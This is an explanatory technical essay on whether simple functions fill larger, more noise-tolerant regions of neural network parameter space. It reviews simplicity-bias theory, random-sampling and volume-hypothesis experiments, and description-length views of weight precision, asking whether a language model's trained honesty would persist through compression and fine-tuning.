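# Whether simple learned functions occupy robust regions of parameter space

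## What counts as simple, as robust, and as a region of parameter space

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters (its weights and biases), that determine its output for every input. A training algorithm sets the parameters through many small changes that lower the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. A minimum is a setting of the parameters from which no small change lowers the loss. Each possible setting is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each parameter and therefore billions of dimensions for a large language model.

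Many points in parameter space compute the same function. Functions that a person could describe briefly might occupy larger regions of that space, hold up better when someone changes the weights slightly, or be more likely to survive further training. This matters in practice because a developer who has trained a language model to be honest will usually go on to compress it, so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and then to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Honesty seems to have a short description (roughly, "don't assert what you take to be false"), but hoping that this will make the trait last means treating several different ideas as one.

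### A network with two weights

A network that multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v outputs uvx. If every training example follows the rule "double the input", the loss is lowest wherever uv = 2, for example at u = 1 and v = 2 or at u = 100 and v = 0.02. These minima form a curve in the (u, v) plane rather than a point.

In larger networks, even more parameter settings compute the same function. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) describes two reasons for this in networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. The network's outputs stay the same if a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive factor and its outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. They also stay the same if two hidden neurons are swapped along with their connections, so ten hidden neurons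 can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) adds a further symmetry, flipping signs, for some other kinds of neuron.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, use the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes a parameter setting to the function it computes. In the two-weight network, this map takes (u, v) to the slope uv. The map is many-to-one, and some functions take up more of parameter space than others. If u and v are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, about 3.6% of draws give a slope within 0.01 of zero, and about 0.07% give a slope within 0.01 of two. A draw is therefore about fifty times as likely to give a function that outputs roughly zero as one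 that roughly doubles its input, even though the sampling rule does not single out either function.

To measure the size of a region, we therefore need a tolerance and a distribution. The settings with a slope of exactly two form a curve, which has zero area, so the region has no size unless we allow some tolerance. Networks that round their output to yes or no have a tolerance built in. The settings with a slope within 0.01 of two form an endless band, whose area is infinite unless we weight it by a distribution. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, encountered such infinities in real networks. One of their remedies is to measure a region's size by the probability that a network's random starting weights fall inside it.

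Total volume is the share of all parameter settings, under a stated distribution, that compute a given function. Local volume is the size of the neighbourhood around one setting. Scherlis and Belrose define this neighbourhood as every point that can be reached by moving in a straight line from a trained network, in any direction, before the loss or the behaviour has changed by more than a chosen amount. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate that a random parameter setting has a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in that neighbourhood, so comparing volumes in practice means comparing exponents.

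### Simple

The description length of a function is the number of bits it takes to specify it in a given code, so it depends on the code. The most general version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the object in a fixed programming language. Switching languages changes this length by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. The constant hardly matters for long objects, but it can make up most of the length for short ones.

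To apply this to a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, we list its outputs for all 128 input combinations as a string of 128 bits. The function "copy the first bit" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which a very short program can print. A string produced by 128 coin flips almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. A search for the shortest program would have to run candidates that never halt, and no method reliably identifies them beforehand. Compression gives an upper bound, because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the original. Valle Pérez and colleagues mostly use Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads through a string and adds a word to a dictionary whenever it meets a stretch it has not yet recorded, so regular strings need few words. They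 average the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiply by the logarithm of the string's length.

The proxy has known flaws. A short program generates the digits of π, but a compressor finds no pattern in them. The score also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, which isn't part of the function, though Valle Pérez and colleagues judge this effect negligible for plain numerical order. They also tried other proxies, including the size of a minimized Boolean expression and the balance of zeros and ones. These all correlate but detect different regularities. For example, the string 101010... has maximal balance but almost no Lempel-Ziv complexity.

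"Simple" can also mean that the weights have a short code. Suppose a sender has to transmit weights good enough to reproduce some behaviour to a receiver with the same architecture. One bit is enough if half of all settings would do, and ten bits are needed if only one in 1,024 would. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) build a code on this principle in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. A hypothesis is simpler for a given model if it fills more parameter volume within an error tolerance, and they estimate the code length using the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In the two-weight network, "double the input" takes about 10.4 bits and "output roughly nothing" about 4.8. Hinton and van Camp had already used a related idea in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They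 controlled the information in each weight by adding random noise to it, reasoning that a weight that still works under noise needs few digits.

If we define a function's simplicity by a code length computed from its volume in parameter space, then "simple functions fill more of parameter space" is true by definition. The claim is informative only if we can measure simplicity without looking at the weights, for example by the length of a program that computes the function.

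Another such measure is average sensitivity. For a function on bit strings, the sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit changes that alter the output, and average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give the example of FIRST, which copies the first bit and has an average sensitivity of 1 regardless of string length. For a majority vote over n bits, average sensitivity grows like the square root of n. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) argues that low sensitivity is a discrete counterpart of smoothness and notes its mathematical ties to other complexity measures, such as decision tree depth.

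Low sensitivity and a short program don't always go together. PARITY, which computes whether the number of ones in a string is even, takes one line of code, but flipping any bit changes its answer. A function of a hundred-bit string could instead depend only on the first ten bits, with a coin flip setting its answer for each combination of those bits. Its average sensitivity would be only about 5, but its table of answers would take about 1,024 bits to write down.

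### Robust

Some authors call a function robust if it has a large total volume, meaning that random parameter settings often produce it. This is a property of the function, given an architecture and a distribution over parameters. The volume hypothesis holds, broadly, that networks do well on new data mainly because the solutions that do so fill most of the low-loss part of parameter space, but authors differ on which volume they consider. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, consider the settings with no training errors and ask how much of that region also gives good results on new data. They note that Scherlis and Belrose focus instead on the volume of low-training-loss basins.

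Noise tolerance is a property of a particular setting of the weights. Adding 0.01 to v when u = 1 and v = 2 moves the slope uv from 2 to 2.01. Adding the same amount when u = 100 and v = 0.02 moves it from 2 to 3. Before the change, both settings computed the same function, with the same shortest program and the same smoothness, so whether "double the input" tolerates noise depends on the weights that implement it. This is part of why *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) argues for measuring simplicity on the function itself. Many popular measures are computed from the parameters, and rewriting the weights can change them even when the function stays the same.

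Researchers usually describe noise tolerance as flatness, meaning how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Sharpness is the opposite. They measure both with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in every direction. With squared error and inputs of typical size one, the steepest curvature in the two-weight network is 2(u² + v²), which is 10 at (1, 2) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.02). *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) analyses networks of this sort and finds that the minima lie in connected valleys, each with a single flattest point. In the valley where both weights are positive, that point is u = v = √2, where the steepest curvature is 8.

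Flatness is also not quite the same as local volume, and the essay *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* warns against equating them. In a real network, the Hessian often shows that the loss has zero curvature in most directions. In those directions, the size of the region depends on higher-order terms that the Hessian leaves out.

The developer cares most about persistence, which depends on both the setting and the content of the further training. Even at its flattest minimum, the two-weight network will soon learn to triple its input if it is trained on examples that do so. The effect is less obvious when the new examples are unrelated to the old behaviour, and results for language models are mixed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often compromises safety behaviour even when the data are harmless. But *Alignment Pretraining*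 (2026) found that good behaviour instilled during pretraining, the long first phase of training on text, persisted through about 728 million further tokens of ordinary capability training.

### From a short description to a lasting trait

The step from "simple" to "robust" can look too natural to need an argument. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) takes it as a premise that simpler functions are "inherently more interpretable and robust". The noise in that work falls on the inputs, though, and a function that shrugs off a garbled input may still break when someone alters its weights. To get from a compact description of honesty to honesty that lasts, the developer needs something like this:

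1. A function with a short description fills a large share of parameter space.
2. A function that fills a large share of parameter space tolerates random changes to the weights, at the setting where training happened to stop.
3. A setting that tolerates random changes keeps its behaviour through further training.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. A short program may be awkward to build out of a given architecture's weights. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, once inputs are long enough, some functions that can be stated in one sentence take up exactly zero share of parameter space in its model of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A region with a large volume may also be narrow in places. The band around a slope of two has infinite area, yet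 at u = 100 it is 0.0002 wide. Finally, training does not push parameters at random. In a space of a million dimensions, a random push typically has about a thousandth of its length along any given direction, whereas a training step can lie entirely along it.

Compression is a rough test of noise tolerance, since quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits and pruning sets some of them to zero. Its effects on honesty are mixed. *UniComp* (2026) compared compression methods across 30 datasets and found that scores for robustness, safety and ethics held up most consistently, while truthfulness and fairness varied more. *ACE-Compression* (2026) tested compressed models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and scored both how closely their free-text answers matched reference answers and whether they picked the truthful option from a list. Under quantization, the two scores held up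 about equally well. Under sparse compression, which removes weights, the free-text score held up better, which the paper attributes to a shift in style rather than any gain in truthfulness. A developer who checked only the free-text score might miss the damage.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a large loss of honesty after supervised training on a specialist domain. It concludes that the model still contains the information about which questions are beyond it, but its answers no longer reflect that information. Restoring a small set of neurons to their pretrained values, with some adjustment to fit the new task, recovers the honesty. So a trait may survive in the weights even when it no longer shows in the behaviour. All of this bears on the later steps of the chain, and it remains unknown how long a description honesty needs in a machine.

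Researchers hold roughly three views of how simplicity and robustness relate. Valle Pérez and colleagues think that the parameter-function map assigns vastly more of parameter space to simple functions than to complex ones, and that flat minima are likely to follow from this. Others, from Hinton and van Camp to Urdshals and colleagues, treat tolerance of error in the weights as itself a measure of how simple a network is. A third view is that a short description and tolerance of weight changes are separate properties, which coincide for some functions and architectures but not for others.

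## The view that simple functions take up more of parameter space

Suppose someone trains a network with seven yes-or-no inputs on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training examples perfectly, one for each way of assigning yes or no to the remaining 64 combinations. A learner that chose among these functions at random would, on average, get half of the unseen combinations right. Trained networks often do much better, even when they have far more parameters than examples and could have fitted the data in any of these ways.

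Ard Louis and co-workers at Oxford, including Guillermo Valle Pérez, Chico Camargo and Chris Mingard, think the main reason networks generalize is the parameter-function map. If simple functions fill vastly more of parameter space than complex ones, almost any method that searches for a good fit should find a simple one. The rules people want networks to learn also tend to be fairly simple.

### A ceiling on the volume of complex functions

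The theoretical part of the case comes from algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest programs. An old result in that field, the coding theorem, says that a universal computer fed with random bits will print a given string with probability close to 2^(−K), where K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A neural network isn't a universal computer, but Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version that covers ordinary maps from inputs to outputs. For a network, the inputs of the map are parameter settings (rounded to finitely many digits, so that we can count them) and the outputs are functions. The argument goes like this:

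1. Take the map and the number of parameter settings as given. A short program can go through every setting, work out which function it computes, and tally the share P(f) of settings that compute each function f.
2. From the tally, the program can assign each function a code word, with shorter words for commoner functions. A standard method gives f a word of about log₂(1/P(f)) + 1 bits. A function that fills 1/1,024 of parameter space gets about 11 bits.
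3. The tallying program and the code word together pick out f, so they are a description of f. K(f), the length of the shortest description, can't be greater than the length of this one.
4. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c), where c is a constant that covers the fixed parts of the program.
5. Up to this point K(f) is the complexity of f for someone who already has the map. If the map itself has a short description, including it adds little, and the ordinary K(f) will do.
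6. Nobody can compute K(f), so we substitute an estimate from a compressor and let two constants absorb the errors. The result is P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) − b).

The constants a and b depend on the map and the compressor but not on f. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing the logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity among them. The result is usually between 0.1 and 10, and their default guess for b is zero. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the bound, so a function 20 bits more complex than another has a bound about a million times lower. The last step is an educated guess, because the unknown constants are certain to be negligible only for very complex outputs. No one has been able to explain why the bound works as well as it does on small systems.

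The map also needs a short description, many more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, and some nonlinearity. It mustn't produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, which, like the digits of π, have short descriptions that a compressor can't find. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks qualify. Their map amounts to "read the parameters, put them into the network, and evaluate it on every input". The length of that description grows only logarithmically with the number of input variables n, while a typical function takes 2^n bits to write down. They consider the pseudorandomness condition the least understood. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that, even for simpler systems, researchers have yet to determine which ones will show the bias.

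An example from Dingle and colleagues shows why the map needs a short description. They multiplied strings of 32 bits by a 32-by-32 matrix of random plus and minus ones, then turned each entry of the result into a 0 or 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. Specifying the matrix takes 1,024 random bits, while specifying an output takes only 32, so the matrix's random entries determine which outputs are common. When they instead built the matrix from shifted copies of one regular row, the common outputs were simple. The random matrix resembles a network layer with frozen weights. The parameter-function map avoids the problem because it takes the weights as inputs, so its description includes only the architecture.

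This is only an upper bound, so a simple function can still have a tiny volume, but the combined volume of such functions must be small. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) shows that all the outputs at least ten bits below the bound together take up about 1/512 of the inputs, again up to an unknown constant.

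More seriously, the bound doesn't establish any bias. If each of the 2^128 functions on seven bits had the same share of parameter space, all of them would still satisfy the bound. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, and establish a bias for the simplest possible network, a perceptron, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is positive.

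A perceptron with two inputs and weights of size 3 and 2 outputs 1 for three of the four input combinations if both weights are positive. With weights 3 and −2 it does so for two of them, with −3 and 2 for one, and with −3 and −2 for none. If plus and minus signs are equally likely, each of these counts has probability 1/4. Mingard and colleagues prove that the counts are equally likely for any number of inputs and any sizes of weight. With seven inputs, each count from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only one function outputs 0 everywhere, so that function has probability 1/128. Seven functions output 1 for exactly one input combination, and their probabilities add up to 1/128. Far more functions correspond to each count near 64, but their probabilities also add up to 1/128.

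So lopsided functions take up more of parameter space, on average, than balanced ones. The proof extends to deeper networks in the limit of infinite width, where each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias. Lopsidedness is only a crude proxy for simplicity, but when Mingard and colleagues sampled random perceptrons and compared functions with the same balance, they often found a further bias towards functions that compress well.

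### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the prediction on a larger network, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, one binary output and about 2,000 parameters. It can express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions on seven bits. They drew all the parameters at random up to ten billion times, recorded each resulting function as a 128-bit string, and counted how often each string appeared.

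In ten billion draws, some functions came up over and over. If all functions had equal shares of parameter space, the chance of seeing even one function twice in that many draws would be less than one in a billion billion. When the researchers ranked the functions from most common to rarest, the function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r). The constant 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, not a number the researchers tuned. On this curve, the most common function fills about 1.1% of parameter space and the thousandth most common about 0.001%.

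Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the shares span 39 orders of magnitude, if the curve holds all the way to the rarest function. Most of that range is extrapolated from the fitted curve. Ten billion draws can't measure a share much below one in ten billion, so the data cover roughly the top eight orders of magnitude.

To relate volume to simplicity, they took 100 million draws and plotted each function's frequency against its Lempel-Ziv complexity. Every high-frequency function had low complexity, and the frequencies stayed below an upper bound of the predicted form. The other complexity measures they tried showed the same pattern. Gaussian and uniform sampling distributions of several widths produced nearly the same ranking curve. When they trained the network, it did worse on unseen inputs as the target function became more complex, as expected if the map favours simple functions.

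Counting doesn't work for realistic networks, because no function would ever come up twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a formula for the probability of any set of outputs in an infinitely wide network, after checking it against direct counts on sets of ten images. They generated labellings of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using a four-layer image network with random parameters. The more probable labellings were also simpler, in the sense that fewer of the images lay close to a boundary between classes. The researchers also scrambled some of the labels in training sets of 10,000 images. As they scrambled more labels, the share of parameter space that fitted the set fell by many orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that fitting real labels takes up more of parameter space than fitting noise. It's weaker evidence about individual functions,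 since the formula is for a network of infinite width.

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied random networks without requiring them to fit any data. Pakman and colleagues summarize the result as showing that an overwhelming fraction of parameter space gives functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. This complexity depends on the architecture, so it may not be low for every network.

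### Complex functions need more conditions on the weights

The sampling results don't explain where the bias comes from. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives an explanation that doesn't depend on Kolmogorov complexity, and introduces it with a toy code. Suppose a model stores exactly 100 bits and reads them as a description of a function, stopping at the first end marker and ignoring the rest. A function whose description takes 10 bits, including the marker, leaves 90 bits free, so it takes up 2^90 of the 2^100 possible strings, or 1 in 1,024. A function that needs 50 bits takes up about one in a million billion. Every string is equally likely, so the bias toward functions with short descriptions comes entirely from the ignored bits.

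If the model accepted only strings that end at the marker, each description would occur exactly once and the bias would disappear. Having many parameters is therefore not enough to produce the bias, because simple functions must also leave more of them unused than complex functions do.

Networks have idle parameters of this kind. If a hidden neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Buzaglo and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about a small "teacher" network that computes the target function and a wider "student" network of the same depth. Every weight takes one of a fixed number of values, including zero, as in any computer.

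Suppose the teacher and student networks each have ten inputs, one hidden layer and no biases, with three hidden neurons in the teacher and 100 in the student. The student has 1,100 weights. It will compute the teacher's function if three of its hidden neurons copy the teacher's and the other 97 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 30 incoming weights and 100 outgoing ones, and the remaining 970 can take any value. With four possible values per weight, the teacher's function fills at least 4^(−130), or 2^(−260), of the student's parameter space. If the function needed all 100 neurons, the same calculation would give a lower bound of only 2^(−2,200).

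Even a share as small as 2^(−260) limits how many examples the student needs. Suppose we draw students at random until one gets every training example right. On average, a draw matches the teacher at least once in 2^260 tries, so the search should end within roughly that many draws. It is in effect choosing from a list of about 2^260 candidates that was fixed before anyone looked at the data. A candidate that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 0.9^N chance of getting N random examples right. Once N is large enough, probably no candidate on the list with that error rate gets them all right.

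The precise version is as follows. Let p be the share of parameter space that computes the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, the random student will have an error below ε if the number of training examples is greater than

(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The student above needs about 1,900 examples to reach an error below 10% with 95% confidence. Under a bound based on counting all its weights, it would need about 15,300. A related result in the same paper limits the total volume of bad solutions. With 3,000 examples, it's very likely that only about four in a billion of the students that fit the training data are wrong on 10% or more of inputs.

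The bound is weaker for plain deeper networks, because each neuron copied from the teacher also needs zero weights on its inputs from every surplus neuron in the layer before it. If two neighbouring hidden layers have 100 neurons each in the student and ten each in the teacher, copying the teacher there fixes 1,010 of the student's roughly 10,100 parameters. If each neuron has its own scaling factor, as in many practical designs, setting that one factor to zero switches the neuron off, and the bound counts only 300 parameters. So the result that the student's width hardly matters holds for networks with scaling factors. For plain networks, the number of fixed parameters falls roughly midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the teacher's size and the student's.

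This is about the cleanest argument for the view, but its notion of simplicity depends on the architecture. A function counts as simple if a narrow network of the same depth can compute it, which is not necessarily the same as having a short program. Nobody knows how narrow a teacher could be for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the error rate of ResNet18, an image network that misclassifies about 30% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their bound would account for that error rate if there were a teacher one-eighth as wide as ResNet18, with about 241,000 parameters. They can't check whether there is one, because ordinary training may fail to find such a small network even if it exists.

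### Large weights weaken the bias

For some years, an obvious objection was that researchers could observe that networks favour simple functions and that they generalize, but couldn't weaken the simplicity bias to see how generalization changed. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using networks whose neurons apply tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. If the random weights in such a network are large enough, it enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and simplicity bias is weaker. In ReLU networks, the size of the weights makes almost no difference to the bias.

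Their main network had seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons. They varied the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8, trained on 64 of the 128 input combinations, and tested on the rest. On simple targets, the networks that started with large weights did much worse. They typically settled on functions more complex than the target, while the networks that started with small weights typically settled on simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

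Even with a standard deviation of 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias is still too weak to make a random network likely to compute a simple function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each function's share of parameter space shrinks like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this balance with a standard deviation of 1. If the shares shrink only like 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level grows like 2^(0.2K), and functions with 100 bits of complexity are collectively about a million times as common as the simplest ones. So a simple function can take up more of parameter space than a complex one even when simple functions collectively take up less.

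Larger initial weights also change how training proceeds, so worse performance alone wouldn't prove that volume is responsible. Mingard and colleagues have a better argument. They multiplied the share of parameter space at each level of complexity by the chance that functions at that level would fit the training data. The product predicted fairly well the complexity of the functions found by training, for both small and large initial weights. They also trained larger tanh networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Larger initial weights and more layers made these networks generalize worse too, but they were too big for the same calculation.

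The bias toward simple functions depends on the kind of neuron and the distribution of the weights as well as on the function. The same function can therefore take up different volumes of parameter space in different networks.

### Whether training follows volume

A large volume matters to a developer only if training tends to end up in large-volume regions. Practical training adjusts the weights step by step rather than drawing them at random. It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, or its stochastic version, SGD, which works out each step from a small batch of examples.

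Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the parameter settings with no training errors close to uniformly, and used this assumption to calculate upper limits on the error of trained networks. For a network sorting MNIST digits into two groups, the limit was 13.4% and the true error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the true error was 32.0%.

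They tested the assumption by training their seven-input network many times on sets of 118 input combinations and recording how often it arrived at each function. These frequencies closely matched the ones they calculated for random sampling, with some scatter. They used two variants of SGD for the comparison because plain SGD often failed to fit the examples. The match was much worse when they assumed smaller weights in the calculation. In their image experiments, the variance of the trained weights was about a tenth of what they had assumed for random sampling. They suggested this might mean that SGD is biased toward better solutions than volume alone would predict, perhaps because it finds flat minima more often.

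A more direct test is to leave out gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a procedure called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits the whole training set. According to Buzaglo and colleagues, the resulting networks in small experiments generalized as well as ones trained with SGD. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalize well occupy more of parameter space than those that don't.

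Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reran Guess and Check and came to the opposite conclusion. According to Pakman and colleagues, they found that the random networks generalized worse than those trained with SGD, and they attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized the networks and normalized the loss. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not Guess and Check. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, supported the volume explanation. They used molecular simulation methods to estimate how much of parameter space corresponds to each level of performance. In many of their models, most of the low-loss region performed as well as carefully tuned SGD or better, though in one case the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

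Pakman and colleagues noticed that the two sides had used very different amounts of data. Guess and Check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen examples, because almost no random network fits them all, and Peleg and Hein had stopped at 32, with only two classes. Yang and colleagues had used much larger training sets. To study the sizes in between, Pakman and colleagues needed a way to measure volume without drawing random networks until one fit the data.

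The networks in this study have weights that can only be +1 or −1, so the volume of a region is the number of settings in it. The base network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. A random walk was used to estimate the density of states, a term from physics that here means the number of settings for each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. At each step the program flips a few weights, usually between three and nine, and computes the new pair of accuracies. It's more likely to accept the move if its running estimate of the number of settings with that pair is low. Each visit to a pair raises the estimate for it, which makes further visits less likely. When the walk is visiting all the pairs about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts, and the program refines them with smaller and smaller corrections. Several walks ran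 in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the longest run took 645 hours.

The finished estimate gives the most common test accuracy among settings that get every training image right. The number of these settings falls so steeply on either side of that accuracy that a random choice among them would almost certainly land near it. On MNIST with 30 training images, the base network's typical solution got 28.5% of test images right, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 300 images the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table gives gradient descent's lead, in percentage points, for all the networks that Pakman and colleagues tried. Fashion-MNIST is a similar set of images of clothes.

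| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that each side was right for the amount of data it studied. With few training examples, many different functions fit the data and most generalize poorly, but gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more examples, the solutions become more alike, and the typical one is closer to what gradient descent finds. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a rival to it, because the distribution over functions is a property of the network, while how well a solution generalizes depends on the test data.

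This is a plausible reconciliation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the first row of the table suggests. The deeper network's gap on MNIST went back up between 300 and 600 images, although its accuracy under gradient descent varied by four to six points between runs, so the rise may be noise. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. Measured by error rate, the base network's typical solution on MNIST made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so by this measure typical solutions moved closer to gradient descent only on Fashion-MNIST.

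Even at 600 images, gradient descent was still 5 to 14 points ahead in every case, and the data don't show whether the gap would close at 6,000 or 60,000. Pakman and colleagues say that they set out to isolate a geometric effect, and that networks with two-valued weights differ from the ones people normally train. One difference that is especially important for robustness is that a weight limited to +1 or −1 can change only by flipping its sign, so counting such networks can't show how well a trained network would tolerate small random changes to its weights.

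## The view that tolerance of weight error is a measure of simplicity

A second group of researchers measures a network's simplicity by how precisely its weights must be specified. Suppose a sender transmits one weight, a number between −1 and 1, to a receiver who has the same architecture. If the network works whenever the weight is within 0.1 of its trained value, the sender can divide the range into ten intervals of width 0.2 and send the number of the interval that contains the weight. The receiver uses the middle of that interval. This takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the weight has to be within 0.001, there are 1,000 intervals and the message takes about 10 bits. Over a million weights, the difference is about 6.6 million bits, so the more tolerant network has a much shorter description and counts as simpler.

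### Paying for precision

Hinton and van Camp wanted to stop networks from overfitting, or learning quirks of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. They used the minimum description length principle, which favours the model for which the fewest bits are needed to describe both the model and its errors on the data. They thought the usual way of encoding weights was wasteful because it assumed the same fine precision for every weight, even though a network may need only a rough value for some.

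Their alternative was to replace each weight with a cloud of possible values, a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. A cloud seems to cost more than a number, since the sender now has two quantities to convey. They got around this with what they called the "bits back" argument:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one precise value from the cloud.
2. The sender transmits this value in a code that both sides agreed on beforehand, followed by the network's errors on the training examples.
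3. The receiver can now reconstruct the correct outputs, run the same learning algorithm, and recover the cloud.
4. From the cloud and the value, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used. These bits could have carried some other message, so the sender deducts them from the cost of the weight.

Suppose the agreed code suits weights with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the sender draws a weight from a cloud with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Sending the value to a precision of 2^(−20), about a millionth, takes 21.5 bits on average. The receiver gets 18.7 of them back, so the net length is 2.8 bits. If the cloud's standard deviation is 0.001 instead, the net length is 9.4 bits. The precision of the transmitted value cancels out, so the net length depends only on the cloud's width and position.

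Adding noise to the weights shortens their description but lengthens the description of the errors, so an intermediate amount of noise minimizes the total length. For a single weight that multiplies inputs of size one, Hinton and van Camp's formula for this total is lowest when the noise is about s/√n, where s is the typical size of the network's errors and n is the number of training examples. Quadrupling n halves the best noise level and adds one bit to the weight's description, so the description length of a weight grows like half the base-2 logarithm of n.

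In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew a box in parameter space around a trained network to show how far all the weights could move at once before the error passed a chosen limit. A bigger box means the weights can be specified in fewer bits, and their algorithm looked for weights with both a low error and a big box. In one test, networks had to learn from 200 noisy examples whether a point's first coordinate was positive. The noise kept any method from achieving an error rate below 9.27%. In ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while the search for big boxes ended 0 to 0.25 points above it. The search also switched off all but one of the hidden neurons and disconnected the irrelevant second coordinate.

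So a penalty on precision led to a network that is simple by almost any standard. But the rule in this test was itself very simple, so the result can't show whether tolerance and simplicity go together more generally. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found that larger networks, despite their many parameters, can compress their training data even when the compressed size includes those parameters.

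Compressibility also leads to guarantees about error on new data. Urdshals and colleagues credit such guarantees to *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018). If random noise in the weights barely changes a network's outputs, rounding errors of a similar size usually won't either. A network rounded to k bits is one of at most 2^k candidates, so a counting argument like the one Buzaglo and colleagues used for random networks limits how often the rounded network is likely to be wrong on new examples.

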